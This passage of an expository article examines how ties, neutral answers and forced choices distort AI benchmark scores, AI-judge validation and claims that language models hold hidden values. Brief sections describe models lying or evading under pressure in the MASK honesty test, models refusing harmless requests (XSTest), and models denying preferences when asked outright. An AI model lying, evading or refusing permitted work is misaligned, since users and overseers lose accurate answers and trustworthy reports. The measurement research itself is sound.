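The "no ties" scores don't exactly match the results of either giving ties half credit or dropping them. Graders who called a tie may also have had to say which piece they would pick. If so, they must have picked the model in about 53% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's ties and 54% of Pro's to produce these scores. That would mean they had almost no hidden preference, and half credit would be a good approximation.

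OpenAI's tables for two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, report wins and ties only as a combined share. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* describes a chart that splits GPT-5.4's score, but it gives the shares as 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties, which can't both be right. By the formula above, GPT-5.5 has more wins than losses unless ties exceed 69.8%, which is hard to believe given that GPT-5.2 Thinking tied in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead would disappear if ties exceeded 34.6%, which is more plausible. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval.

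The combined score also makes it hard to rank the newest models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5, but it could still have more clear wins if it tied less often. Checking this requires the separate shares of wins and ties. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the GDPval win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option where the data include it.

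Even reporting the shares of wins, ties and losses separately doesn't show how large a win or loss was. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. The experts judged GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of verdicts (catastrophic in about 3%), and better than the professional's in another 23%.

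### Ranking models that allow ties

GDPval compares each model with a person, but a leaderboard ranks dozens of models from comparisons between many pairs. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, for example, uses GDPval's tasks to give models Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

The usual statistical basis for such ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which the Chatbot Arena leaderboard uses to rank chatbots from users' votes. It gives each contestant $i$ a strength $\lambda_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

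$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

The probabilities of $i$ winning and $j$ winning add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. An analyst with ties in the data therefore has to drop them, count every tie as half a win for each side, or use a different model.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge calls a tie when the two contestants seem too close to separate. A parameter $\theta \geq 1$ sets how close that is:

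$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \theta\lambda_j}$$

The probability of a tie is one minus the sum of both sides' chances of winning. At $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, instead adds a separate term for ties:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}}$$

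The chance that $i$ wins has the same denominator, with $\lambda_i$ as the numerator, so the ratio of wins to losses is $\lambda_i / \lambda_j$ for any value of $\nu$.

The table applies each method to the example with 30% wins, 25% ties and 45% losses. The middle column is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, the model's chance of winning if ties were impossible.

| Method | Model's chance without ties | Human's lead in Elo points |
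|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 40.0% | 70 |
| Davidson ($\nu = 0.68$) | 40.0% | 70 |
| Rao–Kupper ($\theta = 1.69$) | 42.0% | 56 |
| Bradley–Terry, half credit | 42.5% | 53 |

With only two contestants, the choice again affects the size of the lead but not which one leads. On a leaderboard where many models score within a few points of each other, a 17-point difference could change their order.

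The Rao–Kupper model also shows how much a score can depend on the graders' readiness to call a tie. If the strengths stay the same as in the table and only $\theta$ changes, the results are:

| Graders' readiness to call a tie | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\theta = 1$) | 42% | 0% | 58% | 42% | 42% |
| Moderate ($\theta = 1.69$) | 30% | 25% | 45% | 55% | 42.5% |
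| High ($\theta = 3$) | 19% | 49% | 32% | 68% | 44% |

The wins-or-ties score rises from 42% to 68% although the work is no better, while the half-credit score barely changes. A forced choice between the two pieces of work would give 42% with any of these graders. Forced choice is therefore the better measurement when graders perceive differences equally well but vary in how readily they call a tie, as it was for doctors with different cut-offs. However, it can't distinguish a pair of nearly identical pieces from a pair that graders disagree about.

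### What causes a draw?

Under the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, a tie is evidence that the contestants are about equally strong. GDPval's results fit this assumption badly. Against professionals, GPT-5 lost 1.72 times as often as it won, and GPT-5.2 Thinking won 1.71 times as often as it lost. With one tie parameter for all comparisons, both statistical models would predict almost the same share of ties for each, but the actual shares were 3.3% for GPT-5 and 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI may have changed the graders or their instructions between the two tests. Graders may also find it harder to choose between two good pieces of work than between a good one and a flawed one.

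In chatbot arenas, users vote on two anonymous replies to their own question. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws also depend on the question, and that many occur because it is so easy that both chatbots answer it well. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. When the researchers left both chatbots' ratings unchanged after a draw, the ratings predicted results 1% to 3% better in relative terms, across three arena datasets and four rating systems.

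A strong and a weak chatbot might both name the capital of France correctly. A rating system that treats the draw as evidence of equal strength will lower the strong chatbot's rating and raise the weak one's, even though the question was too easy to separate them. If a leaderboard receives many easy questions, its ratings will understate the differences between chatbots on hard ones.

The improvement in prediction is small, so draws may still be useful evidence. Two chatbots that draw on hard questions are probably similar. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the draws but uses a more flexible model of how often chatbots tie, which fits arena votes much better.

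### When majority labels reverse a result

Disagreement between graders creates a similar problem to ties. Suppose 100 people compare chatbots A and B on 100 questions. Everyone prefers A on 40 questions, and B wins each of the other 60 by 55 votes to 45.

| What the analyst counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 67% | 33% |
| Majority label for each question | 40% | 60% |

Majority labels reverse the result because they give a 55–45 split as much weight as a unanimous vote. A is the better choice for someone using one chatbot for every question, because it satisfies more people overall. If the chatbot can vary by question, it is better to follow the majority labels and send 40 questions to A and 60 to B.

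Now suppose an evaluator replaces the people with an AI judge, a model that picks the better of two replies. If the judge always picked the majority's favourite, it would agree with the human labels on every question, but its picks would put B ahead by 60% to 40%. A judge can therefore agree perfectly with majority labels and still rank chatbots differently from how people's votes would.

Ties complicate this kind of check for GDPval's automatic grader, a model that imitates the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues code a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the tested model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. They define the agreement between verdicts $H$ and $A$ as $1 - |H - A|$. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automatic grader and human experts, and 70.8% between experts.

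Half credit makes "tie" a safe answer, because it always earns at least 0.5 whatever the other verdict is. A grader that always answered "tie" would average $0.5 + T/2$ agreement, where $T$ is the share of ties. That is 52% with GPT-5's share of ties and 61% with GPT-5.2 Thinking's, so 65.7% agreement would be less impressive on a set of comparisons with many ties.

### How disagreement can flatter an AI judge

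Evaluators often validate an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Correlation* that this test can hide errors. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labelled each of 10,000 sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 3 (now an old model), labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer.

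They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows how the results changed when the researchers grouped the pairs by how many people chose the most common label.

| Pairs | Share of dataset | People with one another | Judge with human majority |
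|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three of five agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge disagreed with people on 11% of the pairs that all five people labelled the same way. It seems to match people over the whole dataset, but its apparent lead came from the pairs on which people disagreed with each other.

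Elangovan and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation in which each item has two artificial human labels and a third label chosen at random. If there are only two possible labels and the humans disagree, the random label must match one of them. On these items, it therefore matches each human's label half the time, while the two human labels never match each other.

| Share of items on which the two humans disagree | Human–human agreement | Random–human agreement |
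|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

When human labellers disagree on more than half of the items, random labels look better than theirs. Any labeller, even a useless one, can therefore beat human agreement if the dataset is contentious enough.

The human score of 1.00 on MNLI's unanimous pairs calls for caution for the same reason. The researchers selected those pairs because all five people agreed, so the score had to be 1.00. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates how much better another person would have done than the judge. It is still a solid finding that the judge disagreed with all five on about one in nine of the pairs that people found clearest.

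The overall comparison is also uneven, because the human score measures agreement between individual people, while the judge's score measures agreement between its most common answer and the human majority. The table below converts the results to percentages. The first and third human figures follow from the shares of unanimous and split pairs.

| Human comparison | People | Judge with human majority |
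|---|---|---|
| One person with another person | about 80% | 82% |
| One person with the majority of all five | 88% | 82% |
| One person with the majority of the other four | about 84% | 82% |

The judge is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. The second row slightly favors people, because each person's vote helps decide the majority. The third row removes that advantage and is the fairest comparison of one person with the judge. The person is only narrowly ahead in that row.

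Grouping the data doesn't always reverse the ranking. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the judge trailed people overall, at 0.63 to 0.68. It still trailed after the items were grouped, with a wider gap on clear cases, at 0.69 to 1.00.

### AI judges on questions that divide people

On the MNLI pairs where only three of five people agreed, agreement between people was close to chance (alpha = 0.04). The judge gave nearly the same answers each time it was run on these pairs (alpha = 0.93), even though the researchers had set the temperature to 1 to encourage variety.

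Sampling the judge 20 times and keeping every answer would still have shown little of the human disagreement, so reducing its output to one answer is not the main cause here.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges consistently picked a winner between two chatbot replies even when human annotators disagreed about which was better. Many of these disagreements arose because the request left something open or because people liked different styles of reply, so they weren't simply mistakes.

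Turning disagreement into one winner can distort a ranking. Suppose half of users like short replies and half like long ones, and two chatbots differ only in length. Users' votes would split 50–50. A judge that always prefers longer replies would give every win to the chatbot that writes them, and running the judge more often would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items people agree on and items they don't. For subjective ratings, they also propose comparing the distributions of human and judge ratings. A judge that always gives one answer then can't get a perfect score just by matching the most common human answer.

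### Letting raters choose every reasonable answer

Even the full distribution of human votes can mislead if each rater had to choose one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable.

They model how a forced rating arises in two steps. Let $\theta^*$ be the shares of people who would give each response set after careful thought. Some people make careless mistakes, and a matrix $E$ gives the probability of reporting each set when the considered set is another. Then, if a person has to choose one option from a set of several, a matrix $F$ gives the probability of choosing each. The resulting shares of forced ratings, $O$, are

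$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

If nobody makes careless mistakes, $E$ changes nothing. On a yes-or-no question, the share of forced "yes" answers is then

$$O_\text{yes} = \theta^*_\text{yes} + f\,\theta^*_\text{both}$$

where $f$ is the chance that someone who finds both answers reasonable picks "yes". People and judges may have different values of $f$, and different combinations of $\theta^*$ and $f$ can produce the same forced ratings.

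Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two AI judges that decide whether online comments are toxic. The table shows how people and the judges would rate one comment.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Both are reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Chance of picking "toxic" if both are reasonable | 25% | 75% | – |
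| Forced rating of "toxic" | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| "Toxic" is at least a reasonable answer | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Judge B's forced ratings match people's exactly, and judge A's have the opposite majority. An evaluator who looked only at forced ratings would choose B. But A has the same response sets as people and differs from them only in how it chooses when both answers are reasonable. If a website removed comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, A would make the right decision and B the wrong one.

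*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, while its original version tested toxicity ratings with five commercial models. The revised paper reports that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced ratings can result in one that performs up to 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets, though the typical loss would be smaller.

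Forced ratings do little harm when nearly every item has only one reasonable answer, because $F$ then has little to distort. They can also work if people and judges choose between reasonable answers in the same way. An analyst can't check either condition from forced ratings alone, but could by collecting both kinds of rating on a sample of items.

For simplicity, the decomposition also assumes that people are equally likely to make careless mistakes, and that everyone with the same response set is equally likely to pick each option in it. In practice, a cautious moderator might pick "toxic" whenever in doubt, while another might pick "not toxic". Researchers who use response sets don't need to model that choice, though people may still differ in what they count as reasonable.

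### Which people does the judge agree with?

All these methods assume that the evaluator has asked the right people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tests how much the choice of people matters, using the SummEval dataset of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

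Instead of recording only the judge's most likely rating, Narayanan used its full response distribution to calculate an average:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(r)$$

A judge that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 3 and 0.4 to a rating of 4 gets a score of 3.4, whereas argmax would record 3. Narayanan then measured how well these scores correlated with each panel's average ratings.

| Quality rated | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers |
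|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge would appear to track human opinion fairly well to an evaluator with only the expert ratings, but hardly at all to one with only the crowd ratings. The main pattern stayed the same when Narayanan used argmax ratings, so reducing the judge's distribution to one answer did not cause the gap between panels.

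Larger models didn't close the gap either. Across six Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't simply answering at random. But their ratings varied mainly with the news article, and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary. The experts' ratings did differ between systems, which is what most evaluators would want from a test of summarising.

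Researchers sometimes correct a correlation for noise in human ratings by dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For coherence, the crowd panel's reliability is 0.83, so its correlation with the judge rises only from 0.030 to 0.033. The correction can't help when a panel is consistent but rates something different from what the judge rates.

Merging the panels would hide the problem because the combined correlation would describe neither group. If both panels' averages had the same spread and equal weight, the judge's correlation with the combined ratings would be about 0.41, which readers could mistake for moderate agreement with people in general.

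Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels differ, and expertise may not be the only reason. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once, working separately. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of models. Few datasets keep ratings from two separate panels for the same items, so it is unclear how common such large gaps are.

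## Do forced choices make models appear to hold values they lack?

When researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, its answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues presented this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) as one of several signs that language models develop value systems nobody intended.

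Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions. They described two states of the world, A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and kept the share of replies for each outcome. This preserves more information than argmax would, but the model still had no way to call two outcomes equal.

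They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and chose the values that best fitted the replies under

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% of the preferences of a program that answered at random. So GPT-4o's forced answers had a consistent order.

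To get exchange rates, they fitted a curve for the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$. If two countries have the same slope $a$, then $N_1$ lives in the first are worth $N_2$ in the second when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

The exchange rate depends heavily on the slope $a$. A gap of 0.23 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives an exchange rate of 1.3 to 1 if $a = 1$, but 10 to 1 if $a = 0.1$. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each outcome, the same gap means the model picks the favoured country only 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference between countries in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved.

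### Adding a neutral option

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) retested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries. Each question compared one life in one country with one life in another. On a four-point scale, the model could strongly or somewhat prefer either option. A five-point version added "No preference" in the middle.

On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" all 330 times (55 pairs, two orders and three repeats), so all 11 countries had exactly the same score. If the answers were independent, the other four options together probably had an average probability below 1%, so argmax was not hiding a close second choice.

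The retest undermines the inference that the model believes some people's lives matter more because its forced answers ranked them. The same model treated lives as perfectly equal when it was given one extra option. A reader who saw only the forced answers would have had no hint of this.

Khan and colleagues reproduced the uneven forced answers, so GPT-4o does lean towards some countries when it has to pick. A system that must allocate something scarce and cannot abstain might show the same lean. Mazeika and colleagues had also written that the model may deny such preferences "if asked outright", which is roughly what happened in the retest. The retest never varied the number of lives. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't show what GPT-4o would do with a neutral option and ten lives on one side.

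The neutral option is one of many details that can change a result. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked five models to rate pairs of cover letters written in different cultural styles. Changing the scale from four points to five or six shifted the ratings, but usually by less than asking the models to give reasons before rating, although the two effects were measured slightly differently.

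The number of definite options matters too. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions that reflected care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. Models judged one action alone or chose among two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from a list, but agreed with it comparatively often when it appeared alone. These answers can be consistent, since a person can find several actions acceptable and still prefer one. Llama-3-70b often chose the authority action from a list but rejected it when it appeared alone. That could also be consistent if the model saw authority as the least bad choice on a list without a "none of these" option.

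### Stated and revealed preferences

Many researchers compare what models say they value (stated preferences) with what they choose in a concrete situation (revealed preferences). *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how neutral options affect this comparison in 24 models.

For stated preferences, the models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. In the expanded format, models could also answer "Equal Preference", which is a tie, or "Depends", which is closer to an abstention because it gives no verdict without more information.

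In the stated comparisons, models gave neutral answers, leaving the pair unranked, between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still chose an action most of the time, while versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always gave a neutral answer.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and ranked the 16 values by the remaining answers. They then compared the stated and revealed rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

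| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Neutral answers allowed, then dropped | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could conclude from the second row that models largely act on their values, or from the third that they don't. Whether capability was related to how well the rankings matched also depended on the format. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable ones had better-matched rankings in the second row (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02), but the first and third rows showed no clear relationship.

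The rise in the second row makes sense if forced answers to close comparisons are mostly noise, because a model that can decline those is ranked on pairs where its preference is clearer. The drop in the third row is harder to interpret. So few choices may remain that the ranking is unreliable, so the drop doesn't show that models act against their stated values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. A model that is neutral on 90% of them decides only 12, but putting all 16 values in a single order takes at least 15.

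Dropping neutral answers also discards some cases of agreement. If a model answers that honesty and privacy are equally important, and then gives a neutral answer to a dilemma between them, the two answers agree. "Depends" is different because it is a sensible reply to an abstract question about honesty and privacy, but less so to a dilemma that already includes the circumstances.

### A ranking that survives abstention

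Forced choice doesn't always create the preference it measures. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, place or object, such as two different nationalities for the same person. They attributed each claim to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

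Under forced choice, models generally preferred governments as sources, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models kept the same ranking.

Many models hardly used the new option to abstain, so this was an easy test for them. All three OLMo models gave abstaining an average probability of about 1% or less. But three Qwen models and the largest Llama model gave it between 30% and 59% when the claims had no sources. Only two of the 13 rankings changed, so at least two of these four models kept the same ranking despite their strong tendency to abstain.

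The contrast with Khan and colleagues' result probably has two causes. First, a government register is usually better evidence of someone's nationality than a stranger's post, so a model has a reason to favor one answer even when it can't be sure. A question about two lives offers no similar reason. Second, Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of all the answers, so they could still detect a preference when abstention was the most likely answer.

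### Is "no preference" an evasion?

A defender of forced choice can reply that GPT-4o's neutral answers reflect only how its developer trained it to answer. Few of the people whose approval guides post-training would endorse ranking nationalities. On this view, the neutral option lets the model avoid choosing, and removing that option exposes a real disposition.

Survey researchers have long debated the same question about people. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that respondents who find a question tiring often "satisfice," or settle for an answer that is merely good enough, such as "no opinion." Krosnick and colleagues tested this in 2002 with experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option attracted people with less education, people who put little effort into the interview, and people near the end of a long questionnaire. Leaving it out didn't make people's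 answers less consistent over time. Many people who say they have no opinion apparently do have one and could report it with more effort.

Forcing people to answer can reveal a view they already hold, but it can also lead them to produce one on the spot. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues surveyed people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

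Mahajan and colleagues cite Krosnick's 1991 paper to support dropping neutral answers. Krosnick gives a reason to doubt that neutral answers show indifference, but the same reasoning suggests that some of them conceal preferences. The ranking left after dropping them therefore covers only the views a model expressed, which may not be all the views it has.

It is unclear how far the human findings apply to models, which don't get bored near the end of a questionnaire, but training could still make a neutral answer the easiest one to give. Researchers could test this by checking whether models give fewer neutral answers when they reason first, as Krosnick's account would predict for people who put in more effort.

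The evasion argument also assumes that the forced answer is more genuine than the neutral one, but both come from training. A developer who trains a model to treat lives as equal may have taught it only to say they are equal, or may have taught it to choose accordingly. Researchers can tell which only by looking at what else the model does.

Researchers can also start with cases where indifference is known to be right. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses descriptions of imaginary users, one of whom is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. Separate tasks ask a model to report the stated preference, make a forced choice, or choose with an "indifferent" option available. If the model reports the indifference correctly but favours vivid finishes whenever it must choose, misunderstanding the description can't explain that lean.

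### Reversing the order and raising the stakes

A model with no preference still has to pick one when the only options are A and B. Reversing the order of the options will show if it chooses at random or always picks the same letter.

| Model's habit | Picks Japan when it is option A | Picks Japan when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
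| Prefers Japan | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Leans to Japan and to "A" | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference between two options by giving the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Across many models, averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

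Averaging over both answer orders is the best reply to the claim that forced choice created the unequal values. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries and always chose the same letter, the averaging would have produced 50–50 splits and exchange rates of 1 to 1. Khan and colleagues also used both orders, and their four-point ratings were still uneven. A fixed preference for one letter therefore can't explain the result.

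This argument has limits. Averaging would improve the fit whatever made the model favor a letter, so the improvement doesn't prove that the habit reflects indifference between the options. The car example can't distinguish a tie from an inability to compare, because it changes the amount by thousands of dollars rather than a small sum such as $100. A model could also break ties by content instead of position, just as someone might always take the blue one of two otherwise identical mugs but not pay much to keep doing so.

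Varying the number of lives on one side can help distinguish a tie-breaking habit from a real preference. A model that chooses Japan only to break ties should switch when the other side has two lives instead of one, while a model that values one life in Japan as much as ten on the other side should keep choosing Japan until the other side has about ten. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers, which makes their finding stronger than a ranking from one-to-one questions would be. Varying the numbers would also help interpret neutral answers. A model that values lives equally should answer "no preference" when the choice is one life against one and choose the ten when it is ten against one, while a model that is avoiding the subject might stay neutral in both cases.

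Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a broader version of the stakes test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome good or bad and three with more. They arranged the seven versions from least to most worth choosing and compared each with the same 30 other outcomes, in both orders. If $p_t$ is the share of choices that version $t$ wins, a coherent model should satisfy

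$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition for 41.3% of the comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it. So a model could prefer one outcome to another and then reject an improved version of the first.

The condition is strict, because one small dip in seven values counts as a failure, but a version that always wins or always loses passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. The experiment doesn't directly retest the exchange rates between countries, because Ajayi and colleagues left out categories whose outcomes could only vary in quantity. But it weakens the idea that forced answers come from one well-ordered set of values. The gain from reasoning suggests that some of the disorder comes from answering too quickly.

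### Does the preference affect later behaviour?

If a model cares more about one outcome than another, it might work harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the original study's forced choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. Rankings fitted to the models' answers predicted 94% of choices on new pairs, so these preferences looked as coherent as those in the original study.

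The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

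| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first-named version | Clear gains, out of 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large average effect. The other rows show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. The promised outcome could still affect the models' work. When a win would have funded something generally harmful, their work beat a version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, excluding outright refusals.

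However, effort is a demanding test of preference, because a translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. A model may also treat an imaginary sponsor as part of a writing exercise. Preferences could still affect later behaviour that is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that, in open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

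Forced choices therefore seem to predict some other choices, but there is only weak evidence that they reveal goals a model will work towards. For the country rankings, the most informative experiment would give a model a realistic allocation task, with different numbers of people on each side and an option to treat them equally.

### Middle answers in other alignment tests

Some tests of model behaviour avoid the problem by offering a neutral answer that is sometimes correct. BBQ, a test of social bias that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, asks questions about two people from different groups and always includes an "unknown" option. In half of the cases, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. In the other half, an added sentence gives the answer, so a model that always says "unknown" gets those questions wrong.

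For the unanswerable questions, BBQ's bias score multiplies the error rate by the lean of the definite answers:

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_\text{stereotyped}}{n_\text{definite}} - 1\right)$$

If a model says "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions and picks the stereotyped person in 8 of the other 10, its score is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. Splitting the 90 "unknown" answers evenly between the two people would give the same score, and is equivalent to giving half credit for ties. If the model were forced to choose and picked the stereotyped person in 80 of the 100 questions, its score would be 0.6. The lower score is a better guide to what users will see, while the higher score shows what might happen if they insisted that the model pick a person.

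MASK, a 2025 test of honesty by Ren and colleagues, separates evasion from lying. It first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. A reply that contradicts the belief is a lie, and one that commits to neither side is an evasion. The usual headline is the share of replies that are lies, so evasions help a model's score. In this invented example, the choice of score decides which model looks more honest:

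| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 40% | 25% |
| Evasive | 20% | 50% |
| Lies | 40% | 25% |
| Share of replies that aren't lies | 60% | 75% |
| Truthful share of all replies | 40% | 25% |
| Truthful share of definite replies | 50% | 50% |

Models X and Y are equally truthful when they commit to an answer. Y is a better choice for someone worried about deception, and X for someone who needs an answer.

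Refusal tests have a similar middle category. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, tests whether models refuse harmless requests and sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, uses harmful requests. It scores refusals zero and grades other replies by how specific and convincing they are, so a vague answer gets only partial credit.

Counting partial compliance as either full compliance or refusal can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose one model fully complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and partly complies with 30, while another fully complies with 25 and refuses the rest. The first model's failure rate is 10% if only full compliance counts as a failure and 40% if partial compliance counts too, while the second's is 25% either way. Counting partial compliance as half a failure would make the two rates equal. The right weight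 depends on the request, because half of a set of dangerous instructions may be useless or may contain the one step the user was missing.

### Were people's "unsure" answers kept?

Comparisons with human opinion often leave out people's middle answers before any model is tested. Khan and colleagues compared models with people from 15 countries on 180 survey questions, choosing only questions with four ordered options, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They then converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, which had no value for "don't know". A separate survey in the same study did include "undecided" as its middle option.

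*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared language models with US opinion polls. It left refusals out of the main similarity score and compared them separately. It included hedging options such as "neither" in the score and placed them at the average of the other options. This keeps people who hedged in the comparison, but treats "neither" as a position halfway along the scale, which may not be what they meant.

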